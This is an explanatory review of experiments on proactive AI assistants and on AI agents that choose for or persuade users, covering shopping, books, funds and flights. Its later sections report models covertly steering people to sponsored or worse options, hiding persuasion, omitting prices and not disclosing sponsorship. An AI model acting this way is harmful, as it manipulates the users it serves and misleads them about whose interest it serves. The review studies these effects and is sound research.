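An assistant can also take the lead after the user has asked for something. A direct assistant answers a request for a laptop with a list of well-rated models, while an exploratory one first asks whether it is for games, work or study. In *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System*, Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2025) had 139 people go through two scripted conversations about buying clothes, one of each kind. The scripts were about the same length and contained the same information.

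People who gave high ratings for enjoyment, usefulness, novelty and the quality of the conversation were more likely to prefer the exploratory style. The researchers were surprised that this was also true of people who gave high ratings for effectiveness, which one might expect to favour the direct style. Preferences also varied with age, gender and how much control people like to have, and the participants fell into five groups with different tastes. Questions are only worth the time if they lead to better clothes or a quieter hotel. This experiment could not test that because the conversations were scripted and did not change with anyone's answers.

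### Help by button or by timer

The recommender experiments don't separate the timing of help from its content. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) kept the help the same and varied only what triggered it. They gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red car. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget that fell by 1 cent a second and by 5 cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

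One group of 22 could press a button at any time and choose how many moves they wanted. A second group of 22 set a timer before each puzzle, for example to get five moves after ten seconds of inactivity. In both groups, the software then took over the board and made moves from the shortest solution, and people could stop it. The last 22 people worked alone.

All three groups made similar progress on the puzzles. The AI's moves were more efficient than people's own but cost money, and people who worked alone ended up with slightly more money left than the timer group. The two groups with help used about the same amount, 24 moves per assisted puzzle with the button and 21 with the timer.

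The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1. They rated the quality and sufficiency of the help at 4.8 and 3.8. Neither difference was statistically significant until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. They ran 15 such comparisons, and four were significant. The adjustment is debatable because the way help arrives can affect how often people use it, so this is only weak evidence that people like automatic help more.

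It is more surprising that people didn't like the timer less, since its help arrived after an average pause of 7.3 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds before people pressed the button. But the timer group had decided when help would come and how much they would get. Someone who knows that ten idle seconds will bring five moves can also ask for them by waiting, much as others did by pressing the button.

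Luo and colleagues asked the people who had worked alone what kind of help they would have wanted. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically preferred help on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help triggered by failed attempts. Nobody in the group had received either kind of help, but their answers suggest a reason why a single setting is unlikely to suit everyone: a pause may mean that one person is stuck and another is planning.

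### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Pauses are just as ambiguous in writing. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-week trial at Google DeepMind of an editor in which people set up their own AI "partners". A writer gives each partner a role, such as finding evidence, and specifies when it may step in, such as when a claim lacks support. If the software determines that this condition is met, a small tag appears beside the text and fades after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opens a suggestion phrased as a question, and the writer can then have the partner insert or revise text.

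The 16 participants, all employees of a large software company, created 54 partners and received 1,100 suggestions over 66 writing sessions. They ignored 58% of the suggestions, took ideas from 20%, and had the partner edit the text after the other 22%. Their response depended heavily on what had triggered the suggestion.

| What set off the suggestion | Number | Ignored | Used for ideas | Partner edited the text |
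|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting some text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Selecting a passage is close to asking for help with it, so it makes sense that people ignored fewer of those suggestions. Showing suggestions can be worthwhile even when people ignore many of them. If every opened suggestion counts as wanted, Horvitz's threshold for acting without a request favors showing the tags as long as the harm from an unwanted tag is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a wanted one. A small tag that fades by itself probably meets that condition, but a pop-up window might not.

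The writers rated the help 8.1 out of 10, but there was no comparison group. They generally preferred questions to instructions because questions left the decision to them. Several were wary of the button that made the partner write, because they thought people would click it too readily and explore less if it were always there. But questions were of little use to writers who didn't know enough to answer them. One writer objected, "You actually have to tell me what I missed."

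Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, compared questions with ready-made text. Fifteen people each outlined two stories while another participant played the AI, using drafts from a language model and sending suggestions at well-chosen moments. For one story, the suggestions were sentences that the writer could add with a click. For the other, they were questions about where the plot might go. The system started the exchange both times, so only the form of the suggestions differed.

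Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership with the questions. They also found the work more mentally demanding, felt more time pressure, and credited the AI with a smaller contribution. After a suggestion of either kind, they typed 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that suggestions help people who are stuck. But every session included suggestions, and people who get stuck often recover by themselves, so the suggestions may not have caused the increase in speed.

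### Are unrequested suggestions easier to reject?

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary chat assistant with software that also offered ideas after 20 seconds without typing. Eleven engineers wrote one short story with each, and felt better able to express themselves with the second tool. The researchers had expected unrequested ideas to make a story feel less the writer's own, but ownership did not differ significantly, and neither did workload or control. With only 11 participants, the study would miss all but large differences.

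Yoshida and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that unrequested ideas have a "low cognitive cost of rejection". They reason that someone who has worked hard on a prompt may feel obliged to use the result, but can discard an unrequested idea without regret because it took her no effort.

The music chatbot provides a rough test of whether unrequested suggestions are easier to reject, because people could request a critique or receive one without asking. In the taste-based version, they accepted 92% of unrequested critiques and 93% of requested ones. In the diversity-based version, they accepted 81% of unrequested critiques and 77% of requested ones. People didn't consistently accept fewer unrequested critiques, which counts slightly against the hypothesis. The test is weak because requesting a critique took only one click, so people who rejected one had little wasted effort to regret.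 A better test would give people the same suggestions after they had written either a long prompt or none.

Some participants disliked unrequested ideas even though they were free to reject them. One writer in Yoshida and colleagues' study welcomed help with phrasing but said "my territory was invaded" when the software suggested themes without being asked. Another called the software "meddlesome" when it acted by itself, yet liked knowing that it was thinking in the background.

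### An assistant that watches but waits

SpotMe, a research tool from the University of Illinois, monitors a person's screen, speech and mouse movements as they explore a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it either stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly, for example by correcting a misread percentage. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes a study in which 16 people used SpotMe, read its log of decisions, and then chose their own settings.

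Seven of the 16 people allowed SpotMe to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent until they asked. The other three said it depended on things like how well they knew the dashboard. Nine people kept all the sensing switched on, but four of them limited SpotMe to asking first or staying silent until asked. One wanted it to follow everything so that, when asked, it could help without needing an explanation. They were using a researcher's computer that displayed public data, and they might allow less sensing with their own email open.

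Before they saw the log, some participants mistook SpotMe's silence for a delay or thought the system was waiting for a question. The log showed when SpotMe had assessed whether to help and stayed silent. All 16 participants said this helped them understand how it made decisions, though several disagreed with some of them.

Two people were particularly concerned about suggestions on how to interpret the data or where to look next, because these could shape their conclusions. One switched off the interpretation suggestions, calling it "kind of risky" to have an AI tell people what to think about patterns. The other kept both kinds on but thought that a suggestion to look at one state could bias people against the others.

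### Starting an exchange and making the choice

Whoever starts an exchange need not make the choice at the end of it. The experiments include all four combinations:

| | The user decides what to do | The system does it |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts | Typing a critique of a song | Pressing the button for puzzle moves |
| The system starts | Clicking one of RED-REC's options | Getting puzzle moves from the timer |

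Yin and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that people care about the difference between a system starting an exchange and deciding what happens next. The system started every exchange, but writers felt more autonomous when it left the next sentence to them. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' participants let SpotMe offer help but not give it. RED-REC also started the conversation, but changed the feed only after the user had picked a direction, and the study detected no loss in users' sense of control.

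The timer seems to contradict this, because people rated it at least as highly as the button even though it both started the help and moved the cars. But they had set its conditions themselves, much as a Kasbah seller set a lowest price and a deadline, and they risked only a few cents. The result therefore supports letting a system act within limits the user has set when mistakes are cheap. It doesn't show that people would accept a hotel booking they hadn't authorised.

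Other results show that a system can do harm by making the first move, even when the user keeps the choice. The writer who complained of an invasion was free to ignore the ideas but couldn't unsee them. One of SpotMe's users felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded to a half-formed thought. Leaving users more to do also doesn't make all of them feel more in control. One writer in Yin and colleagues' study reported more control with the ready-made sentences than with the questions.

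A system's opening remark can also influence the choice that follows. One RED-REC user described going from boredom to an interest in photography "in about two minutes". Another hadn't noticed pausing on outdoor posts until the software mentioned it, and then decided that hiking and camping were what they really wanted. The software may have detected an existing interest, or its remark may have created one. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of users that they had lingered on a topic they had actually scrolled past. If they took up that topic just as readily, the system's opening remark would be partly determining the choice.

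## Experiments in which an assistant chooses or persuades

The RED-REC user who took up hiking after a remark from the software still picked the posts herself. An assistant can have more influence by choosing for her, as an agent does when it books the Lisbon hotel, or by arguing for one of the options and leaving the choice to her. Researchers have tested both, mostly with films, books and other inexpensive things.

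### Agents choosing among pages people already followed

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, examined how AI agents change the mix of things people end up with. They measured individual diversity and distinctiveness, which is how far a person's choices differ from the most popular ones. Edith Piaf's Facebook page had 69 followers in their data and Eminem's had 12,353, so a Piaf fan scores higher on distinctiveness than an Eminem fan.

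Their first study used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007 to 2012. Each had followed at least 110 pages, which gives the study its 110,000 choices. The researchers randomly paired 100 of each person's pages and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the person, and gave a personalised agent the person's age, gender, ten other followed pages and a 20-line profile based on their status updates.

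Both agents favoured popular pages compared with a random pick from each pair, though the effect was small for the generic agent (Cohen's *d* of 0.21) and even smaller for the personalised one (0.08). Both also spread their picks less evenly over topics, and this effect was larger for the personalised agent (0.31, compared with 0.21). On a second measure of variety, based on the personalities of each page's followers, the personalised agent's picks were slightly less varied than random ones, while the generic agent's were slightly more varied.

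Random picks are a poor substitute for a person's own choices. Suppose someone follows 60 music pages and 40 sports pages and prefers music. Picking at random from each pair would give her about 60% music. If she chose for herself and took music whenever she could, she would get about 84%, because she would pick a sports page only when both pages were about sport. The entropy of her choices would fall from 0.97 to 0.63 bits even with no agent involved. So the first study shows that the agents favoured popular pages and certain topics, but it can't show that they did so more than their users would have.

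### Browsing a catalogue or handing it to an agent

The second study compared agents with people directly. After uploading their ChatGPT histories, 348 participants each browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts in Netflix-like rows and put 10 to 15 titles of each kind into a collection. A separate model condensed each person's history into a 20-line profile. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then received the same catalogues and picked as many titles as each person had, either as a generic agent, which again had no information about the person, or as a personalised agent, which had the profile.

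The researchers also varied the order in which participants saw the titles. Some saw a random order, some saw one that a model predicted would suit a general audience, and some saw one that the model personalised for them. Everyone could look through all 150 titles. The order made no significant difference to how varied people's collections were. It slightly affected distinctiveness, since people who saw the personalised order chose titles that were somewhat more popular than those chosen by people who saw the random order.

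Delegating the choice to an agent made a much larger difference. The generic agent chose titles that were far more popular than the ones people chose (*d* = 2.20), though its lists were somewhat more varied (0.29 on both measures of variety). The personalised agent chose less popular titles than people did (0.74). Its lists covered genres about as evenly as people's lists, but the descriptions of its titles were slightly more alike (0.18). In this direct comparison, neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, although the paper's title says that agents do.

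The distinctiveness score also doesn't measure how much the participants' lists overlap, only how popular each title is in the outside world. If the personalised agent had recommended the same obscure podcast to all 348 people, every one of those recommendations would have counted as distinctive. The generic agent's lists must have overlapped heavily, since it had no information to distinguish one person from another. If everyone delegated to such an agent, each person might get a varied list, but aggregate diversity would fall sharply.

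### One film at a time

These agents picked a whole collection at once. Matz and colleagues also tested agents that picked one title at a time, as happens when someone asks for a film every evening. They tried giving agents the person's own picks from the same catalogue too, with or without the profile. The table shows how each agent's lists differed from people's own, in Cohen's *d*. A negative number means the agent's lists had more popular titles (third column) or less variety (last two columns).

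| What the agent knew | How it picked | Distinctiveness | Spread over genres | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −2.44 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Profile | All at once | 0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Profile | One at a time | 0.57 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Person's picks | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Person's picks | One at a time | 0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
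| Profile and picks | All at once | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Profile and picks | One at a time | 0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

Every agent produced less varied lists when it picked one title at a time. Variety fell most for the agent that worked only from the person's picks. The researchers added each title it picked to the list of past choices it worked from, so one thriller became a reason to pick another. The earlier agent that picked a comedy every evening behaved similarly.

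When the agent had both the profile and the picks and chose all its titles at once, they were less popular than people's own, with no measurable loss of variety. Matz and colleagues put more weight on the trade-off between distinctiveness and diversity, but this result suggests that a designer can avoid it. However, agents with access to a person's picks had to choose other titles, so the experiment compares the person's first dozen films with an agent's second dozen.

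An agent can also match people's variety on average without matching each person's. Participants with unusually varied collections mostly didn't get unusually varied lists from their agents. The main exception was the agent that knew only the participants' picks and chose all its items at once.

Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may choose differently. The instructions may matter as much as the model. The researchers told the personalised agents to consider what "aligns most" with the person's preferences and never mentioned variety, so agents that stayed close to a person's main interests were following their instructions. Matz and colleagues suggest a control that lets users set how much an agent explores. The study compared only the make-up of the lists, so it doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed the agents' films more or less than their own picks.

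### Books placed first and books argued for

An assistant that leaves the choice to the user can still influence it through what it says about each option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured this influence. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, on the understanding that they could receive it afterwards.

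The software randomly picked one in five of the books people saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and without any influence, people would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

Some participants used a search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. The others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the model's searches returned five matching books, with the sponsored one first. In one version of the chat, the model described all five neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these three added a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, and another told the model to hide what it was doing.

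| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Overall experience (out of 5) | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 3.85 | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.16 | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
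| Chat that persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.03 | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.08 | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing search with a neutral chat made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. When the model argued for the sponsored books instead of only placing them first, 34 more people in every 100 chose one. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

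Few people realised what was happening, even though all of them had agreed on the recruitment site to take part in studies that might involve deception. Their main difficulty was noticing any bias at all. When people noticed bias in the openly persuasive chat, about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. That average falls to 17.9% if people who noticed nothing count as zero. Counted the same way, it was 9.5% when the model hid its purpose and 35.1% with the label and warning.

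Participants could swap their book for $1, and about two thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the models produced genuine conviction. But most people may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made them easy to persuade. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a real buyer could do so in a minute.

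The researchers then explained which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. Hardly anyone who had used search changed their mind. Among people who had used the openly persuasive chat, the share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%, a net loss of about one in seven of the original keepers. The fall was just as large among those who had seen the labels all along, so they must have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

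### Praising one book and playing down the rest

Salvi and colleagues also classified the models' descriptions of books by 11 persuasive techniques. In the openly persuasive chat, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others. They nearly always praised sponsored books beyond what the catalogue supported and often linked them to something the reader had said, but they rarely made outright false claims.

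The techniques most closely linked to people choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them so flatly that there seemed no reason to read them. Extravagant praise didn't predict success, probably because almost every conversation contained it. The models chose their own techniques, so these links don't prove cause and effect. For example, readers who already liked the sponsored book may have said more that the model could use to persuade them.

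When the models had to hide their purpose, they described the other books more fully and made fewer personal appeals to the reader. Changes like these statistically accounted for 57% of the drop in sponsored choices. Readers are harder to steer when they get a fair description of each option, even if the assistant still promotes one.

An earlier experiment showed how a chatbot can use a reader's own statements to argue against the reader's first inclination. For *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain chat with GPT-4 for up to ten minutes about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The model promoted the realistic *Norwegian Wood* to a random half and the dreamlike *Kafka on the Shore* to the rest. One reader in the *Norwegian Wood* group liked fantasy and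 crime. The chatbot conceded that *Kafka* was closer to those tastes, asked whether it wasn't exciting to leave one's usual genres, and then recommended *Norwegian Wood* to suit the reader's "adventurous spirit".

Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. This is the difference between pushing people in opposite directions, while the 34 points in Salvi and colleagues' study are the difference between a push in one direction and a neutral chat, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The choice was also hypothetical, as nobody bought or received a novel.

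Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants detected the steering. They had several advantages over Salvi and colleagues' readers: only two books to compare, instructions explaining that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and a £2 reward for correctly identifying whether and in which direction it had steered them. The steering still worked on people who noticed it, though perhaps slightly less well.

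### Steering people to a dearer or worse product

Being steered from one suitable novel to another does little harm. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) tested whether using an AI assistant led shoppers to spend more. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Participants used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

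People who used any of the chatbots spent more than people who searched, by over €1 on average with the steering version. The items bought had similar Amazon ratings in every group. Zac and Gal conclude that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality, though star ratings are a crude measure and may not reflect differences in how long a T-shirt lasts.

The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute part of the effect to the products people saw, because Amazon's search favours best sellers while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. An assistant can therefore increase what people pay even when nobody is using it to steer them.

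In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave investors a choice with a right answer. The investors first decided how many of 100 units of play money to put into an index fund in each of six rounds. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the fund at the end, while provider B charged 6 units and took 3%.

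Before any growth, someone who invests 100 units a round keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 at provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 at provider B, so she does better with B whatever the market does. A is better for someone who invests 50, because she keeps 43.7 there and 42.7 at B.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The share rose to 87% when a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Among people who had invested 66 units or less, 28% chose correctly without advice, and 74% did when the chatbot promoted the better provider. Among those who had invested more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, so being able to choose correctly without help gave limited protection.

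Human advisers working for a commission steered people too. When lay advisers promoted the worse provider, 49% of investors still chose the better one, compared with about 35% when chatbots promoted it. With professional advisers the figure was 38%, and the difference from the chatbots could be due to chance. Most investors sent their adviser, human or AI, only one message, so the persuasion didn't depend on a long conversation.

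However, the stakes were small. With the index's expected growth, someone who invested 100 units a round would lose about 6 pence on average by choosing the wrong provider. People might check the fees more carefully before investing their savings.

### Why labels did so little

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the label and warning lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Even with a 15-point fall, about 46% would have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance. The labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with separate participants from the same recruitment site, so the comparison is less reliable than if both groups had been tested at the same time.

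Greubel and colleagues tested a different kind of disclosure, telling some investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. These investors followed the chatbot's advice as closely as those who weren't told this. But they didn't know which provider earned the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct for the bias. The participants in Werner and colleagues' study had the same problem, because they knew only that the seller preferred some books.

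Salvi and colleagues' labels identified the promoted books, but the researchers suggest that people saw the labels without taking them into account when judging the model's advice. The models' tactics offer another explanation. Playing down rival books was the tactic most closely associated with success, and a label on the promoted book doesn't show that a remark about another book's slow start is also part of the promotion. Some models also undercut the label by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

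People can overlook labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an online experiment with 179 people, inserted personalised advertising into a chatbot's answers. Even when the answers included a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertising. The disclosure did make people find the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Losing some trust in an assistant evidently doesn't stop people from following it, since Zac and Gal's chatbot users also reported less trust than the people who searched, yet spent more.

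### Placing an option and arguing for it

In the studies of reordered catalogues by Matz and colleagues and neutral chat by Salvi and colleagues, software decided what came first, but people judged the options themselves and their choices changed little. Choices changed much more when an agent chose for people or a model supplied the reasons for a choice.

Placement had some effect. In the neutral chat, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, reliably more than the 20% expected by chance. A sponsor who paid for first place would therefore have gained about a third more sales. When the assistant argued for the same books, people chose them at roughly three times the chance rate.

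The difference probably depends on people being able to see and compare the options. Salvi and colleagues' readers could swipe through five books, and Matz and colleagues' participants could browse all 150 titles. Neither experiment tested the effect of leaving options out. The retrieval software in the book study always supplied a fair sample, in which only one book in five was sponsored. An assistant that showed only sponsored hotels, as in the earlier Lisbon example, could steer people to a sponsored hotel without arguing for any of them.

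### Why satisfaction didn't reveal the steering

People rated their overall experience higher with every version of the chat than with search. The neutral and openly persuasive chats both scored 4.16 out of 5, even though the persuasive one led more than twice as many people to sponsored books. The ratings reflected how pleasant the chat was to use and did not reveal the steering. In *Ads that Talk Back*, people even rated answers with undisclosed advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without any.

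Participants also rated how confident they were that their book suited them, and these scores didn't differ significantly either. A hypothetical example shows how steering can leave such scores almost unchanged. Suppose a reader's satisfaction with the five books in a chat would be 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72 out of 100. If the model persuades her to take one of the other four instead of the best, she loses 5 points on average. If this happens to 34 people in every 100, the sponsor's sales would more than double, but average satisfaction would fall by only 1.7 points, or about 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study would probably have missed a fall that small, because with some 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.12.

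A larger survey could detect a loss of that size, but only if it included a comparison group that had not been steered. An individual reader could not make that comparison because she never learned which book she would have chosen after a neutral conversation. Salvi and colleagues could detect the steering because they assigned sponsorship at random and knew how often people would pick a sponsored book by chance.

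## Tests of how AI agents choose and present options

Researchers can also use random assignment to study an AI model's habits without involving readers or shoppers. They show an agent similar sets of options hundreds of times, randomly changing the order, a price or a label, and record what it picks or recommends.

### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Each page shows eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for someone who has given no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and puts one item in the cart. It can't open other pages, so the experiment covers only the final choice from a shortlist.

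The researchers first changed only the products' positions, shuffling them at random. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. An even split would give each watch 12.5%. Among staplers, the agents never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow models. If many shoppers delegated to the same agent, a few sellers could take most of the market.

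That risk is greatest when the user leaves the choice open, as this request did. When the researchers specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost never chose wrongly. More recent models also differ in their favourites. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, compared frontier models' product recommendations in September 2026 and found that they shared a dominant first choice in 28 of 161 categories. Models also tended to recommend their own makers' coding tools, though some GPT models recommended Claude.

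Allouah and colleagues also tested choices with one right answer. They made one of several otherwise identical products slightly cheaper, or raised its rating by 0.1 stars. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheapest item in more than 25% of trials. It missed the better-rated product 71.7% of the time, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Errors became rarer as the differences grew. Missing a 1% discount costs a shopper very little, but the errors show that an agent that can read every listing may still compare them inaccurately.

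### How much the order matters to an agent

For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 random versions of each product page. They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags reading "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only 3 Remaining" (or another small number). They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product *j* is

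P(*j*) = exp(*Uⱼ*) / Σ exp(*Uₖ*)

The score *Uⱼ* adds up contributions from the product's position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. A contribution of *b* multiplies the odds that the model picks the product by *eᵇ*. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row contributed 1.224, which multiplies the odds by 3.4.

If all eight products were identical, an agent without position effects would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted scores give these probabilities instead:

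| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed, so a shop can't arrange its page neutrally for all of them. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and neither did replacing the screenshot with a plain list of product data. The second result suggests that the effect doesn't come from how the models read images. The Lisbon traveller's booking agent would probably receive its hotels as such a list, so whoever orders the list could influence her booking without addressing her or the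 agent.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied the earlier stage, when an agent decides which listings to inspect. They ran 7,000 sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank affected them less. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern that Wadi and Ma did not see in people.

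They also varied reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. When the agents chose among listings, position effects appeared mainly at low effort. More effort also reduced the middle penalty in every model that had one. The ACES results therefore may not apply to agents that reason at length. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money could make its agent more sensitive to order without its users being able to tell.

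Other recent tests give a wide range of results. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent chose the first option it saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the options differed little in other ways. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined tests in which models chose between two texts, such as product descriptions, and saw each pair in both orders. The share of pairs decided by order alone ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models when they chose songs, and more in people. How biased agents are towards the first option depends on the model, its settings and how close the options are.

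### Tags, badges and rewritten descriptions

The random tags in the ACES shop carried no information about quality, but the agents responded to them anyway. Take a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time:

| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

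A seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 92% more and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 138%. There is some reason to trust the badge if the shop awards it honestly, but the page doesn't show whether it does. The shop can therefore use the badge to strongly influence what agents buy.

The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag is small by comparison. Sellers usually buy a sponsored listing to get a better position. Moving from the bottom row to the top would more than make up for the tag with all three models, so advertising to agents can still pay. The odds of being picked would roughly triple with Claude Sonnet 4, double with GPT-4.1, and rise by only about 8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

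Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to AI agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model the sales figures and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite had no measurable effect in three quarters of cases. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on which agent was shopping. The product itself hadn't changed, so shoppers could benefit only if the old description had left out something useful.

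### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

The agent in the ACES shop works for the shopper, but many assistants belong to a company that sells things and whose interests may differ from the user's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), of Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models in that position. Each model played a booking assistant whose system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged it to favour certain airlines. A user then asked for a flight. The assistant had details of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other.

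The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so the more expensive flight wasn't on a better airline on average. They worded the instruction as a suggestion, so the models could decline. Eighteen of the 23 models still recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

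Models also treated users differently according to how rich they seemed. The average rate was 64% when details such as occupation suggested a well-off user and 49% when they suggested a poor one. Another test gave the models the amount of money the user had and the commission the company would earn. The models responded more consistently to the user's finances than to the commission, but they still recommended the more expensive ticket 21% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper one.

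In a second experiment, the user explicitly asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in about 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in nearly all of them. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time.

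No model was safest on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. In a third experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the operator's sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended these lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model shown, including GPT-5.1, did so in at least 60%. However, GPT-5.1 never promoted an unnecessary study service to users who wanted help with a maths problem.

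In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected that the test shows only that language models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users in practice. The second point is right, since the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves. But obedience alone can't explain why one model complied in 83% of trials and another in 28% when both had the same instructions.

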